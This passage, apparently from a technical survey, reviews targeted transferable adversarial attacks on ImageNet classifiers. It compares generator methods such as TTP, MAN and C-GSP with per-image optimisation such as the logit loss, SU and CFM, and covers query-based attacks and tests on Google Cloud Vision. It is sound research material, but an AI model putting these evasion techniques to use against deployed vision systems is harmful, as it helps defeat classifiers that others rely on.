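Naseer and colleagues added TTP's parts one by one to find out where the improvement came from, testing them on a harder victim, a VGG-16 trained on images with altered textures. The first global term alone more than doubled the success of GAP and CD-AP, and the altered copies brought another large increase. Some of TTP's overall lead is therefore due to more varied training images, which the older generators did not have.

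TTP still depends on decision boundaries to some extent when the surrogate is an ordinary classifier, because it compares the 1,000 class scores. A better test of the argument uses MoCo, a network that learned image features without labels and has no class boundaries. TTP trained on MoCo's features transferred better than GAP and CD-AP trained on a labelled classifier. But the attacker still has to collect images known to show the target class, which is a form of labelling.

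### Universal perturbations and auxiliary classifiers

A targeted universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes most images towards one class. Poursaeed and colleagues made these patterns by giving the generator a fixed random input instead of an image. The average success rate over ten targets was 52.0%, compared with 89.1% when the perturbation could vary with the image. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), written at about the same time, also reports targeted patterns for ImageNet.

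In practice, a generator can behave much like a universal pattern. Baluja and Fischer's two perturbation-only designs added nearly the same pattern to every image, in one case a faint piece of a soccer ball. A universal pattern takes little storage and can be applied without running a network. For Inception-v3, it has 268,203 values, whereas a generator has millions of weights. But the attacker still has to compute a new pattern for each target class.

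In 2020, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues returned to optimising each image separately, guided by auxiliary classifiers that each separate one target class from all the others. Naseer and colleagues point out that this requires labelled data, a new classifier for every target and a search for the best surrogate layers to use. In a smaller test with 450 images per target, the stronger version of this attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 48.3% of the time, compared with 69.6% for TTP.

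### The cost of a thousand classes

Han and colleagues estimated what ATN or GAP would need to cover all of ImageNet. At 7.84 million parameters each, 1,000 networks would have 7.84 billion parameters, and training them would take 120 million iterations. With their own method, MAN, they trained one network for all classes in 280,000 iterations. Training time is a bigger obstacle than storage, since the 1,000 networks would occupy about 31 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary disk.

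The figure of 120 million depends on how long each network trains. Han and colleagues based their estimate on 120,000 iterations with 32 images each, or 3.84 million images per target. In their own ImageNet experiments, Baluja and Fischer used 6,400 steps with 20 images each, or 128,000 images per target, which is 30 times fewer. They reported that training took hours. Even this shorter schedule requires 128 million images for 1,000 targets, or about 100 passes through the ImageNet training set.

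TTP also needs pictures of each target. Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 per class, so covering every class would take about as many images as the whole training set contains. If the victim gains a new class, the attacker must collect another set and train another generator. A change of surrogate means retraining all of them. (Some later methods shorten the work for a new target by fine-tuning a shared generator.)

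These resource demands have limited comparisons. Naseer and colleagues' 100-target test required 300 generators, 100 for each of three methods, yet covered only a tenth of the classes with one surrogate. The comparison for GAKer, a later arbitrary-target generator, used 10 TTP models because training 200 would have required too many resources. Yang and colleagues left single-target generators out of their 1,000-class test and reproduced only one, CD-AP, for eight targets, citing training time and storage. As a result, there is little direct evidence on how single-target generators perform across all of ImageNet, and their averages over eight or ten targets may not hold for the other classes.

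### When training pays for itself

Attacking each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set once for each of its 999 wrong classes means 49.95 million attacks. 300-step optimisation would take about 6.2 years of continuous computing at Yang and colleagues' 3.9 seconds per attack. A generator would take about 8.7 days at 15 milliseconds per attack, or under four hours at GAP's reported 0.28 milliseconds, although the measurements may differ in hardware and in how many images ran at once. The generator times exclude training.

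Suppose that training one generator takes T seconds and the attacker wants to perturb N images towards its target. The generator takes less time overall when

T + 0.015N < 3.9N, or N > T / 3.885.

A generator that takes one hour to train saves time overall only if it is used on more than about 930 images. The number of classes does not appear in this formula because each extra class adds both a training run and another N attacks. The saving depends instead on how many images share a target. In a test like the NeurIPS 2017 competition, with 1,000 images and a target assigned to each, each class is the target of about one image on average. To save time there, all 1,000 generators would have to finish training in a total of about 65 minutes, or about four seconds each.

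The same timings give a rough estimate of T. One gradient step, which is a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate, takes about 13 milliseconds. If a backward pass through the generator takes twice as long as its 15-millisecond forward pass, each training image takes about 58 milliseconds. The table applies this figure to the published schedules. TTP's counts include the altered copies but leave out the target images, which take little time to process.

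| Training schedule | Images per target | Time for one generator | Time for 1,000 generators | Attacks per target to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP, one pass through its training images | 100,000 | 1.6 hours | 67 days | 1,500 |
| ATN, Baluja and Fischer's schedule | 128,000 | 2.1 hours | 86 days | 1,900 |
| TTP, all 20 passes | 2 million | 32 hours | 3.7 years | 30,000 |
| ATN or GAP, Han and colleagues' schedule | 3.84 million | 62 hours | 7.1 years | 57,000 |

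These estimates could be several times too high or too low, since larger batches and different networks would change the timings. But the length of training clearly determines which approach takes less time. On Han and colleagues' schedule, training 1,000 generators would take longer than computing all 49.95 million attacks by per-image optimisation. The first row is realistic for some purposes, because Naseer and colleagues found that TTP transferred better after one pass than GAP and CD-AP did after 20.

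The comparison also depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone who only wants to know whether perturbations exist for the surrogate does not need 300 steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a ten-step attack with momentum took 0.13 seconds and had a 99.9% success rate on Inception-v3, averaged over eight targets. At that speed, the 49.95 million attacks would take 75 days instead of 6.2 years. To match that, a single-target generator would have to finish training in about 96 minutes, even with 50,000 images per class.

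Generators do better when the attack must transfer to another model. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, Yang and colleagues measured a targeted success rate of 5.6% for the 300-step attack and 57.6% for CD-AP. Per-image optimisation therefore took about 70 seconds of computing per success. If a tester only needs a certain number of successful examples, an hour of generator training saves time overall after about 90 images instead of 930. This assumes that any image will do. An attacker who needs one particular photograph classified as the target cannot make up for a failure by succeeding on other images.

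## 2019: one network for all classes

The 1,000 single-target generators needed for ImageNet would all learn from the same photographs and surrogate, and differ only in their targets. In 2019, Han and colleagues made the target an input to their network, MAN (Multi-target Adversarial Network), so that it computes G(x, t) instead of G(x). *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) calls this a paradigm shift. Gu and colleagues describe MAN and later generators of this kind with a single objective, minimising the average loss J(x′, t) over both images and targets.

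### How MAN works

An image encoder first turns the photograph into feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where learned patterns appear in the image. A label encoder turns the target t into numbers that the network can combine with these maps. The decoder then produces the complete perturbed image. It has six residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input, and two layers that enlarge the maps to full size.

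Training works as it does for a single-target generator, except that each of the 32 images in a batch comes with its own random target. With x′ = G(x, t), the loss is

J(x′, t) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The first term is the classification loss, again cross-entropy, and the second is the reconstruction loss, which penalises large changes to the image. Han and colleagues set λ to 100 for ImageNet and 800 for CIFAR-10.

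MAN was trained on ImageNet for 280,000 iterations, which cover 8.96 million image-target pairs, or about 9,000 per target class. Each of the single-target generators was trained on more than 400 times as many images for its one class. MAN can work with so few images per class only if much of what it learns for one target also applies to others.

Before testing, they rescaled every perturbation to the same l2 size, a root-mean-square shift of ten brightness levels. Unlike GAP's scaling, this also enlarges small perturbations, and it sets no limit on the change to any single pixel. The perturbations are large for a white-box attack, roughly nine times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to target the least likely class. On CIFAR-10, MAN's success rate peaked at ten to twelve levels and fell slightly at larger sizes.

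### Two ways to insert the label

Both versions of MAN start from a one-hot vector, a list of K numbers with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. They differ in how they combine it with the feature maps M₁, …, Mₙ.

MANc uses concatenation. It turns the one-hot vector into K extra maps T₁, …, T_K, where T_t contains only ones and the rest contain only zeros. A convolutional layer then mixes all n + K maps into n new ones:

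M′ = Conv([M₁, …, Mₙ, T₁, …, T_K]).

This is simpler than it looks. As *Feature-wise transformations*, an article on ways to condition one network input on another, explains, concatenation before a linear layer has the same effect as adding a bias that depends on the condition. The same holds for convolutions, except near the borders of the image. MANc therefore computes

M′ᵢ = Conv(M)ᵢ + bᵢ(t),

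where bᵢ(t) is one learned number for each map and class.

MANr reweights the maps, or channels, instead. A small network converts the one-hot vector e_t into a weight between 0 and 1 for each map, and MANr multiplies the map by it:

g(t) = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁e_t)),

M′ᵢ = gᵢ(t)·Mᵢ.

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues took the idea from the Squeeze-and-Excitation Network, an image classifier. They reasoned that different maps capture features of different classes, so the network should be able to emphasise the maps that suit the target.

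If a map has the values 0, 2 and 4 at three points, adding a bias of 3 gives 3, 5 and 7, while multiplying by 0.5 gives 0, 1 and 2. MANc can therefore add something for the target even where the encoder's output is zero, whereas MANr can only weaken or preserve existing values. The decoder can change the result further in both cases.

Neither method makes the network much larger. MANc has 10.74 million parameters and MANr has 8.55 million, compared with 7.84 million for a single-target generator. For 1,000 classes, MANc therefore adds at most 2,900 parameters per class and MANr adds about 710.

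### GAP++

*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended GAP in a similar way. Its network also concatenates the label with the feature maps, but only after the residual blocks. By the reasoning above, this adds a bias that is the same for every image, so only the last few layers can adapt the perturbation to both the image and the target, whereas MANc has six residual blocks that can do this. GAP++ produces an untargeted attack when the label is all zeros, and learns to do so by targeting the least likely class. Training took half an hour on two graphics processors, but only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

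Mao and colleagues compared one GAP++ network with five separate GAP networks on five MNIST targets, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GAP++ reached its targets between 11.6% and 13.3% of the time, the GAP networks between 11.5% and 12.5%, and a single gradient step about 11%. These rates are all close to the 10% expected from guessing uniformly among ten classes. GAP++ reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50.5%, compared with about 76% for GAP, but most of the extra errors were not the target class. The test gives no evidence that one shared network does worse than five separate ones, but none of them was an effective targeted attack. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that GAP++ transfers poorly.

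### Results on ImageNet

Han and colleagues tested MAN on 5,000 validation images with ten random targets each. To compare MAN with GAP, they also trained each version with one fixed target and tested these networks on all 50,000 validation images.

| Surrogate and victim | GAP, one target | MANc, one target | MANr, one target | MANc, random targets | MANr, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
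| VGG-16, white-box | 99.89% | 99.85% | 99.93% | 99.22% | 99.13% |
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 70.83% | 85.79% | 71.83% | 66.81% | 54.16% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 0.53% | 0.90% | 0.50% | 2.48% | 1.73% |
| ResNet-152, white-box | 99.65% | 99.67% | 99.72% | 98.14% | 98.23% |
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-101 | 73.53% | 52.75% | 77.61% | 55.39% | 49.69% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 19.17% | 3.58% | 20.47% | 7.61% | 5.76% |

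In the white-box tests, one network reached randomly chosen targets 98% to 99% of the time. There could still be a few classes that MAN never reaches. Each class was the target of only about 50 attacks, and the paper gives no success rates for individual classes. An average of 98.14% is possible even if 18 classes fail on every image. Baluja and Fischer found such a failure with "volcano".

MAN also makes a complete white-box test much faster. At the earlier estimate of 58 milliseconds per training image, training it would take about six days. Attacking every validation image with every wrong class as the target would take another 8.7 days, for a total of about 15 days, compared with 75 for ten-step per-image optimisation. For a test of only 1,000 images with one target each, per-image optimisation is still faster, at about two minutes.

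Yang and colleagues later criticised the paper for not fully comparing MAN's multi-target transfer with that of earlier attacks. The paper compares MAN with GAP for only one target, and its tests with random targets include no other method.

### Do too many classes prevent transfer?

MAN's perturbations transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 only 1.7% to 2.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the two versions transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-32 at rates of 90.1% and 92.7%. (The CIFAR-10 rates are slightly too high because the test gave each image all ten labels as targets, including its own. If those easy cases always succeeded, the rates for the nine wrong classes would be about 89% and 92%.)

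Han and colleagues think transfer is harder on ImageNet because the dataset has too many categories. They were explaining their single-target results, so they meant the number of classes the victim model can predict, not the number of targets one generator covers. Either number might matter, but neither explains the whole pattern.

Sharing one network among 1,000 targets can't be the main reason for the failure on ResNet-152, because GAP used a whole network for a single target and reached only 0.53%.

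The number of classes doesn't fully explain the transfer rates either, since it is the same in every row of the table. MANc transferred from VGG-16 to VGG-19 66.8% of the time with random targets. GAP transferred 36 times as often from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 as in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance between these two networks with "sea lion" as the target. Having many classes probably makes it harder to hit a particular one, but the choice of surrogate and victim clearly matters a great deal.

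The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments also differ in more than the number of classes. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, the networks are different, and MAN's training covered about a million images per target class, compared with 9,000 on ImageNet. A better test, which Han and colleagues did not run, would train the same two architectures on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and measure transfer between them each time. Later results at least show that targeted attacks can transfer with 1,000 classes. With targets drawn from all of them, Yang and colleagues reached between 22.9% and 37.4% on six victims, although they used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 20 generators instead of one.

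### Does sharing a network help or harm transfer?

The ImageNet results are inconclusive on this point. Across all the combinations Han and colleagues tested, transfer was higher with random targets in seven cases and with one fixed target in five. They warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because the tests differ. A single target may be unusually easy or hard, whereas random targets average over many classes. The single-target networks also trained for 120,000 iterations instead of 280,000.

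Other differences between the networks can matter just as much. When the target never changes, the label contains no information, and bᵢ(t) and gᵢ(t) are constants that an ordinary generator could learn without it. MAN still often did better than GAP on a single target. Han and colleagues suggest that the label provided extra guidance, but the improvement must have some other cause, such as the extra layers or the reconstruction loss. MANc and MANr also differed widely in this test. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, MANc's examples transferred 3.6% of the time and MANr's 20.5%.

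The same figures cast doubt on their explanation that MANc did better on ImageNet and MANr on CIFAR-10 because large feature maps are harder to reweight. With a single target and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, MANr transferred better than MANc on the same large images. The number of targets may matter more than the size of the maps.

The best evidence on sharing one network across classes comes from a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32 as the surrogate. Han and colleagues trained one MANr network on a fixed target and another on random targets, for the same number of iterations, then tested both on the same target.

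| Victim | Trained on one target | Trained on many targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, white-box | 99.70% | 99.16% |
| VGG-16 | 58.71% | 67.69% |
| VGG-19 | 75.69% | 82.19% |
| ResNet-14 | 90.51% | 93.37% |

Training on many targets improved transfer to all three victim models, even though only about a tenth of the network's training was on the target used in the test. Han and colleagues had conjectured that competition between targets makes a network learn more general features, and they write that this result proves the conjecture.

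That claim is too strong. The network trained on many targets may have transferred better because it had less time to adapt to the quirks of ResNet-32 for that one target. Training the single-target network for a tenth as long would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. Results can also vary considerably between networks of the same design. Han and colleagues list another single-target MANr network with the same surrogate, which reached 79.3% on ResNet-14, compared with 90.5% for the first. That gap is larger than any gain from sharing. On VGG-16 the two single-target networks differ by only 0.15 percentage points, so the gain of nine points there is more convincing.

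Training on more than one surrogate also improved transfer. When Han and colleagues trained MANr on VGG-16 and ResNet-32 together, its transfer rate to VGG-19 was 98.1%, compared with 91.1% for VGG-16 alone and 72.3% for ResNet-32 alone. The paper labels this comparison as multi-target, but the figures for the separate surrogates are identical to those in its single-target results, so it is unclear how many targets the jointly trained generator covered.

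The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that sharing a network among ten targets need not harm transfer and may improve it. On ImageNet, a network of similar size has to handle 100 times as many targets, and Han and colleagues did not repeat the equal-iteration comparison there. Yang and colleagues later varied the number of targets per generator on ImageNet and found that success tended to decline once that number grew too large.

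## 2020 to 2026: per-image methods that transfer better

Per-image optimisation can target any ImageNet class without training a generator, so it would be the obvious choice for many targets if its examples transferred. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides targeted transfer attacks into resource-intensive attacks, which train generators or auxiliary classifiers on extra data, and simple-gradient attacks, which only optimise the image under attack. Until about 2020, simple-gradient attacks on a single surrogate almost never made a different network predict the target class. Changes to the loss, the number of steps and the input have since raised some of their success rates above 80%, but others are still below 10%.

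### Why early attacks failed to transfer

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes tests by the team that came third in the targeted track at NeurIPS 2017. The team ran ten-step attacks on single surrogates and tested the resulting images on many other models. The surrogate generally output the target label. The attacks also lowered the other models' accuracy, but those models output the target label close to 0% of the time.

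To transfer, a targeted attack must move the image in a direction that leads to the same class on both networks. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that gradients towards a target class usually point in different directions on different networks.

Zeng and colleagues studied which parts of an image most affect a network's score for the target. In one example with the target "marmoset", the perturbation worked on the surrogate, VGG-16, through the lower part of a flower crown, but ResNet-50's score for "marmoset" depended mainly on the lower right of the image. The attack failed on all three victims. Over 200 images, the regions important to the surrogate covered about 38% of those important to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 25% of those important to Inception-v3.

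### The vanishing gradient

The usual loss makes matters worse. With the softmax written out, the cross-entropy loss for target t is

J = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its derivative with respect to the target logit is

∂J/∂z_t = −1 + exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = −(1 − p_t).

The size of this gradient is therefore 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target probability. It is close to 1 at the start and falls to 0.01 when p_t is 0.99. The derivative for every other logit is that class's probability, and these also shrink because they add up to 1 − p_t. Once the surrogate is confident in t, the gradient is almost zero, even if another network would need a much stronger signal to output t.

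Gradient size matters when the attack adds gradients together as momentum. If it adds them at their original size, the large early gradients dominate the sum, and the small late ones can hardly change its direction. Without momentum, size has no effect, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, and making the whole gradient 100 times smaller leaves every sign the same.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, found on a sample of only ten images that the last few of 20 steps pointed in nearly the same direction. They call this "noise curing". The usual form of momentum rescales each gradient to the same size, and they object that this gives a late gradient with little useful information as much weight as any other.

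Their solution was to replace cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which measures how far apart two points inside a ball of radius 1 are:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the list of logits divided by its l1 norm, and v is the one-hot vector for the target, reduced slightly so that it lies just inside the ball. Near the edge of the ball, the terms in the denominator approach zero and the distance changes very quickly, so the gradient grows as the logits approach the target. Li and colleagues also added a triplet loss, which penalises the example unless its logits are closer in angle to the target label than to the true label by a set margin.

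The experiments tested each of six networks on examples made using the other five together as surrogates. With 20 steps and a budget of 16/255, a cross-entropy attack with input diversity (random resizing and padding) had an average success rate of 29.1%. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and the triplet loss to 38.0%.

### The logit loss and more steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found a simpler solution. They left out the softmax and minimised

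L = −z_t, so that ∂L/∂z_t = −1.

The gradient on the target logit stays the same size as the surrogate's confidence in the target class grows. At p_t = 0.99, it is 100 times the cross-entropy gradient. The attack also ran for 300 steps, whereas earlier papers on targeted transfer typically used 20 or fewer. All three attacks in the table use momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing across neighbouring pixels.

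| Loss, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps, the losses are within three percentage points of one another, so a short test shows almost none of their eventual difference. It can also rank them wrongly. In a test with several surrogates, the Poincaré and triplet losses led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. Zhao and colleagues think the growing gradients make the search overshoot.

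Other groups have reproduced the result for the logit loss. Wei and colleagues report 71.8% for the same surrogate, victim and number of steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports the same figure for this setup, but it reused Zhao and colleagues' code.

The logit loss only raises the target logit, whereas cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the other classes. This second difference makes it less certain why the logit loss transfers better. *Logit Margin Matters* keeps cross-entropy but divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, so that the target probability approaches 1 more slowly. If the target logit exceeds that of a single other class by 10, the gradient factor 1 − p_t is about 0.00005, and dividing the logits by 5 raises it to 0.12. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this method averaged 39.9% and the logit loss 38.6%. Ignoring the other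 classes is therefore not essential, and keeping the softmax from saturating probably accounts for much of the improvement.

### Harder targets

The standard test assigns each image one target. Zhao and colleagues also chose targets by their rank in the classifier's predictions for the original image.

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
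| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the best loss when the target is already the second most likely class, but attacking that target is almost the same as an untargeted attack. When the target is the least likely class, cross-entropy succeeds less than half as often as the logit loss. Half of an image's possible targets rank below about 500th, so the lower rows of this table matter more to an attacker who wants to reach every class.

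Zhao and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that cover all 1,000 classes. They made a universal pattern for each class by running the logit attack on a plain grey image, then added it to 1,000 photographs. On average across the classes, the patterns succeeded on 65.9% of the photographs for VGG-16, 22.8% for ResNet-50 and 4.7% for Inception-v3. These rates are for the network on which each pattern was made, so they don't measure transfer. At the paper's speed of about three seconds per attack, making all 1,000 patterns takes about 50 minutes, far less time than training 1,000 generators.

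### The logit attack against TTP

Naseer and colleagues found that TTP transferred far better than the per-image attacks they tested. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using the logit loss and ten targets.

| Surrogate and budget | TTP to DenseNet-121 | Logit to DenseNet-121 | TTP to VGG-16 | Logit to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 16/255 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Four ResNets, 16/255 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
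| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets, 8/255 | 63.2% | 92.6% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues claim better results than the resource-intensive methods. However, TTP is still ahead with one surrogate and the usual perturbation budget. The logit attack does much better with four surrogates, and it loses less than TTP when the budget is halved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP relies on recognisable patterns of the target class, which are harder to fit into a small perturbation. They also think that TTP gains less from extra surrogates because, with its large training set, it already learns good features from one.

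### Varying the input

Input diversity changes the image before each gradient step. With a set probability, the attacker resizes the image at random and pads it, then computes the gradient on this version:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α sign(∇J(T(xₖ), t))),

where T is the random transformation. The perturbation then has to work at different sizes and positions, so it can't depend on exactly how its pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding input diversity to a momentum attack raised transfer from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201 from 0.3% to 3.5%, although the second attack also had 20 steps instead of ten. Zhao and colleagues found that input diversity improved targeted transfer substantially by itself, whereas momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference.

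Wei and colleagues based their self-universality (SU) method on a comparison of two attacks. Perturbations made with momentum, input diversity and smoothing transfer better than those made with plain repeated steps, and they also push more *other* images into the target class. Comparing only two attacks gives weak evidence that universality causes transfer, but it suggested a way to improve the search without collecting more images.

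At each step, SU takes a random crop c covering a tenth of the image, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation δ to both the crop and the whole image. It then minimises

J(x + δ, t) + J(c + δ, t) − λ cos(F(x + δ), F(c + δ)),

where F gives the features at a middle layer of the surrogate and cos is their cosine similarity. The first two terms require both versions to look like the target to the surrogate. The third makes their features similar, so that the perturbation matters more than the picture underneath. With cross-entropy, adding the crop raised average transfer from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term raised it to 15.6%.

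The gain is smaller with the logit loss. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, SU raised the success rate from 71.8% to 75.5% after 300 steps but lowered it from 30.4% to 23.8% after 20 steps. Wei and colleagues explain that the logit loss can grow without limit, so it comes to dominate the similarity term, which is bounded.

Clean feature mixup (CFM) also makes the search harder. At each gradient computation, it mixes features from other, unperturbed images in the same batch into those of the image under attack, and the perturbation must produce the target class despite them. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, CFM transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 41.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the logit attack. They note that CFM is not strictly a simple-gradient method because it needs the other images.

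Their "everywhere" method addresses the mismatch between important regions. It divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and places each on an otherwise blank image. The attack then pushes these nine images and the full image towards t together. With this addition, the surrogate's important regions covered about 64% of those of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, up from 38%. The table gives average success after 200 steps on four victims, including Swin, a transformer, which is a different kind of network from the surrogates.

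| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | With "everywhere" | Inception-v3 surrogate | With "everywhere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 49.7% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| SU | 42.2% | 50.7% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| CFM | 60.9% | 69.8% | 12.7% | 26.8% |

CFM with "everywhere" also outperformed the generators. On ten targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 75.5%, compared with 59.8% for TTP and 47.3% for C-GSP trained on those ten classes. The logit attack with "everywhere" averaged 53.9%, less than TTP. The improvement takes much more computation, since each step processes ten images instead of one.

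*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li et al., 2025) extends earlier competition-based attacks by using gradients from an untargeted attack to obstruct the targeted search. The method also pushes the example towards the target class's region in feature space and away from those of other classes. Li et al. report gains over the earlier attacks of 16.1% on convolutional networks and 21.4% on vision transformers.

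### The choice of surrogate

Published results for per-image attacks seem to contradict one another. Yang and colleagues report that the logit attack, using examples made on Inception-v3, reached its target between 0.8% and 6.5% of the time on six ordinary victim models. With targets from all 1,000 classes, its success rate stayed below 5%. *Any Target Can be Offense* reports a success rate of 83.15% for the SU attack when examples made on ResNet-50 were tested on ResNet-152.

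Most of this difference comes from the choice of networks. Zhao and colleagues' logit attack reached only 2.9% to 5.3% from Inception-v3, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. When *Any Target Can be Offense* tested SU from ResNet-50 on Inception-v3, the rate fell from 83.15% to 14.95%.

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 share a design but have different numbers of layers, so they are likely to respond to similar patterns, which can make a test too easy. When Zhao and colleagues included models closely related to the victim among the surrogates, all three losses reached 84% to 88% after 100 steps. But SU from ResNet-50 also reached 81.15% on DenseNet-121 and 75.60% on VGG-19, which are different designs.

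Similarity also can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. The logit attack succeeded 62.7% of the time from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 but 11.2% from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNets and DenseNets are better surrogates because they have skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. They think Inception-v3 may be hard to transfer to because it combines filters of several sizes and has extra classifiers attached during training, but they leave the question open.

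However, when Wei and colleagues tested an attack that varies its input by rendering the image on 3D objects, it transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 66.9% of the time. Adding SU raised this to 72.0%.

Inception-v3 can also be a useful surrogate for training a generator. In Yang and colleagues' tests, CD-AP trained on it reached between 32% and 60% on the same six victims. Per-image search therefore seems to make poor use of this surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, *Any Target Can be Offense* found that neither per-image search nor generators were consistently better. SU reached 83.15% on ResNet-152, compared with 55.68% for a C-GSP generator trained on 200 classes, but on Inception-v3 SU reached only 14.95%, compared with 24.09% for the generator.

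Yang and colleagues measured a 12.4% success rate for the logit attack from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Both used 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The tests used different networks and target classes, but it is unclear which of these differences could account for a sixfold gap. Yang and colleagues attribute their low rates to overfitting, but that does not explain why the same attack worked so much better in the other test.

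### Querying the victim

An attacker who can send images to the victim can avoid the transfer problem. Query-based attacks need no training and can work without a surrogate, because they estimate the gradient from the victim's own answers. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a small distance h along it and then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the target probabilities:

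u · (p_t(x + hu) − p_t(x − hu)) / 2h.

The attacker can average this over many random directions to get a rough gradient, then use it to take an ordinary step towards t. The target can be any class whose probability the victim model outputs.

Estimating one gradient by testing each of Inception-v3's 268,203 input values separately would take 536,406 queries, two for each value. Testing random directions instead takes fewer queries but makes the estimate noisier. For example, 50 directions per step and 300 steps would take 30,000 queries for one image and one target, or about 30 million for all 999 targets. These figures are only illustrative, since the actual number depends on the method and on how precise the gradient needs to be.

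A commercial service may also hide the scores an attacker needs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Google Cloud Vision returned at most ten labels, and only those with a confidence of at least 50%. An attacker starting from an ordinary photograph would usually see no score for the target.

Transfer attacks don't have this problem. Zhao and colleagues made examples on four surrogates and sent them to the service without using its answers to adjust them. The attack succeeded on 18% of 100 images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. Zeng and colleagues later reached 47% using CFM with "everywhere" and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. Both tests counted a success if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the returned list, so these rates are not directly comparable with those on ImageNet classifiers.

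## 2021 to 2022: dividing the classes among several generators

C-GSP is a compromise between training 1,000 single-target generators and using a single network for all classes, as MAN does. Yang and colleagues gave each generator a group of classes, so 20 generators with 50 classes each could cover the whole dataset.

### How C-GSP works

As in MAN, an encoder turns the photograph into N feature maps, but the decoder outputs a perturbation instead of a complete image. A small mapping network supplies the class condition. It takes the one-hot vector e_t for the target and converts it into a latent vector, a list of M numbers that the network learns during training:

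w = m(e_t).

C-GSP copies each of the M numbers across a whole map and places these maps beside the N maps from the encoder. The later layers process all N + M maps together. As in MANc, the constant maps in effect add a bias that depends only on the target. MANc learns a separate set of biases for each class, whereas C-GSP builds them all from the same M maps, so everything that distinguishes one target from another has to fit into M numbers. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises this design because a one-hot vector contains no information about what the class looks like. The generator has to learn that from the surrogate.

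If f is the decoder's output, the perturbation is

δ = ε tanh(f).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value can change by more than ε. Clipping also enforces the budget, but it stops the gradient for any value beyond the limit, so training can't correct that value. With tanh, the gradient shrinks without disappearing. A generator output of 1 gives a change of 0.76ε and keeps 42% of the gradient, while an output of 3 gives 0.995ε and keeps 1%.

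Training works as it does for MAN, with a random target for each of the 32 images in a batch. It minimises the average of

J(x + ε tanh(G(x, m(e_t))), t),

where J is again cross-entropy. Unlike TTP, C-GSP doesn't need photographs of the target classes, and unlike MAN, it doesn't need a second loss term to keep the changes small.

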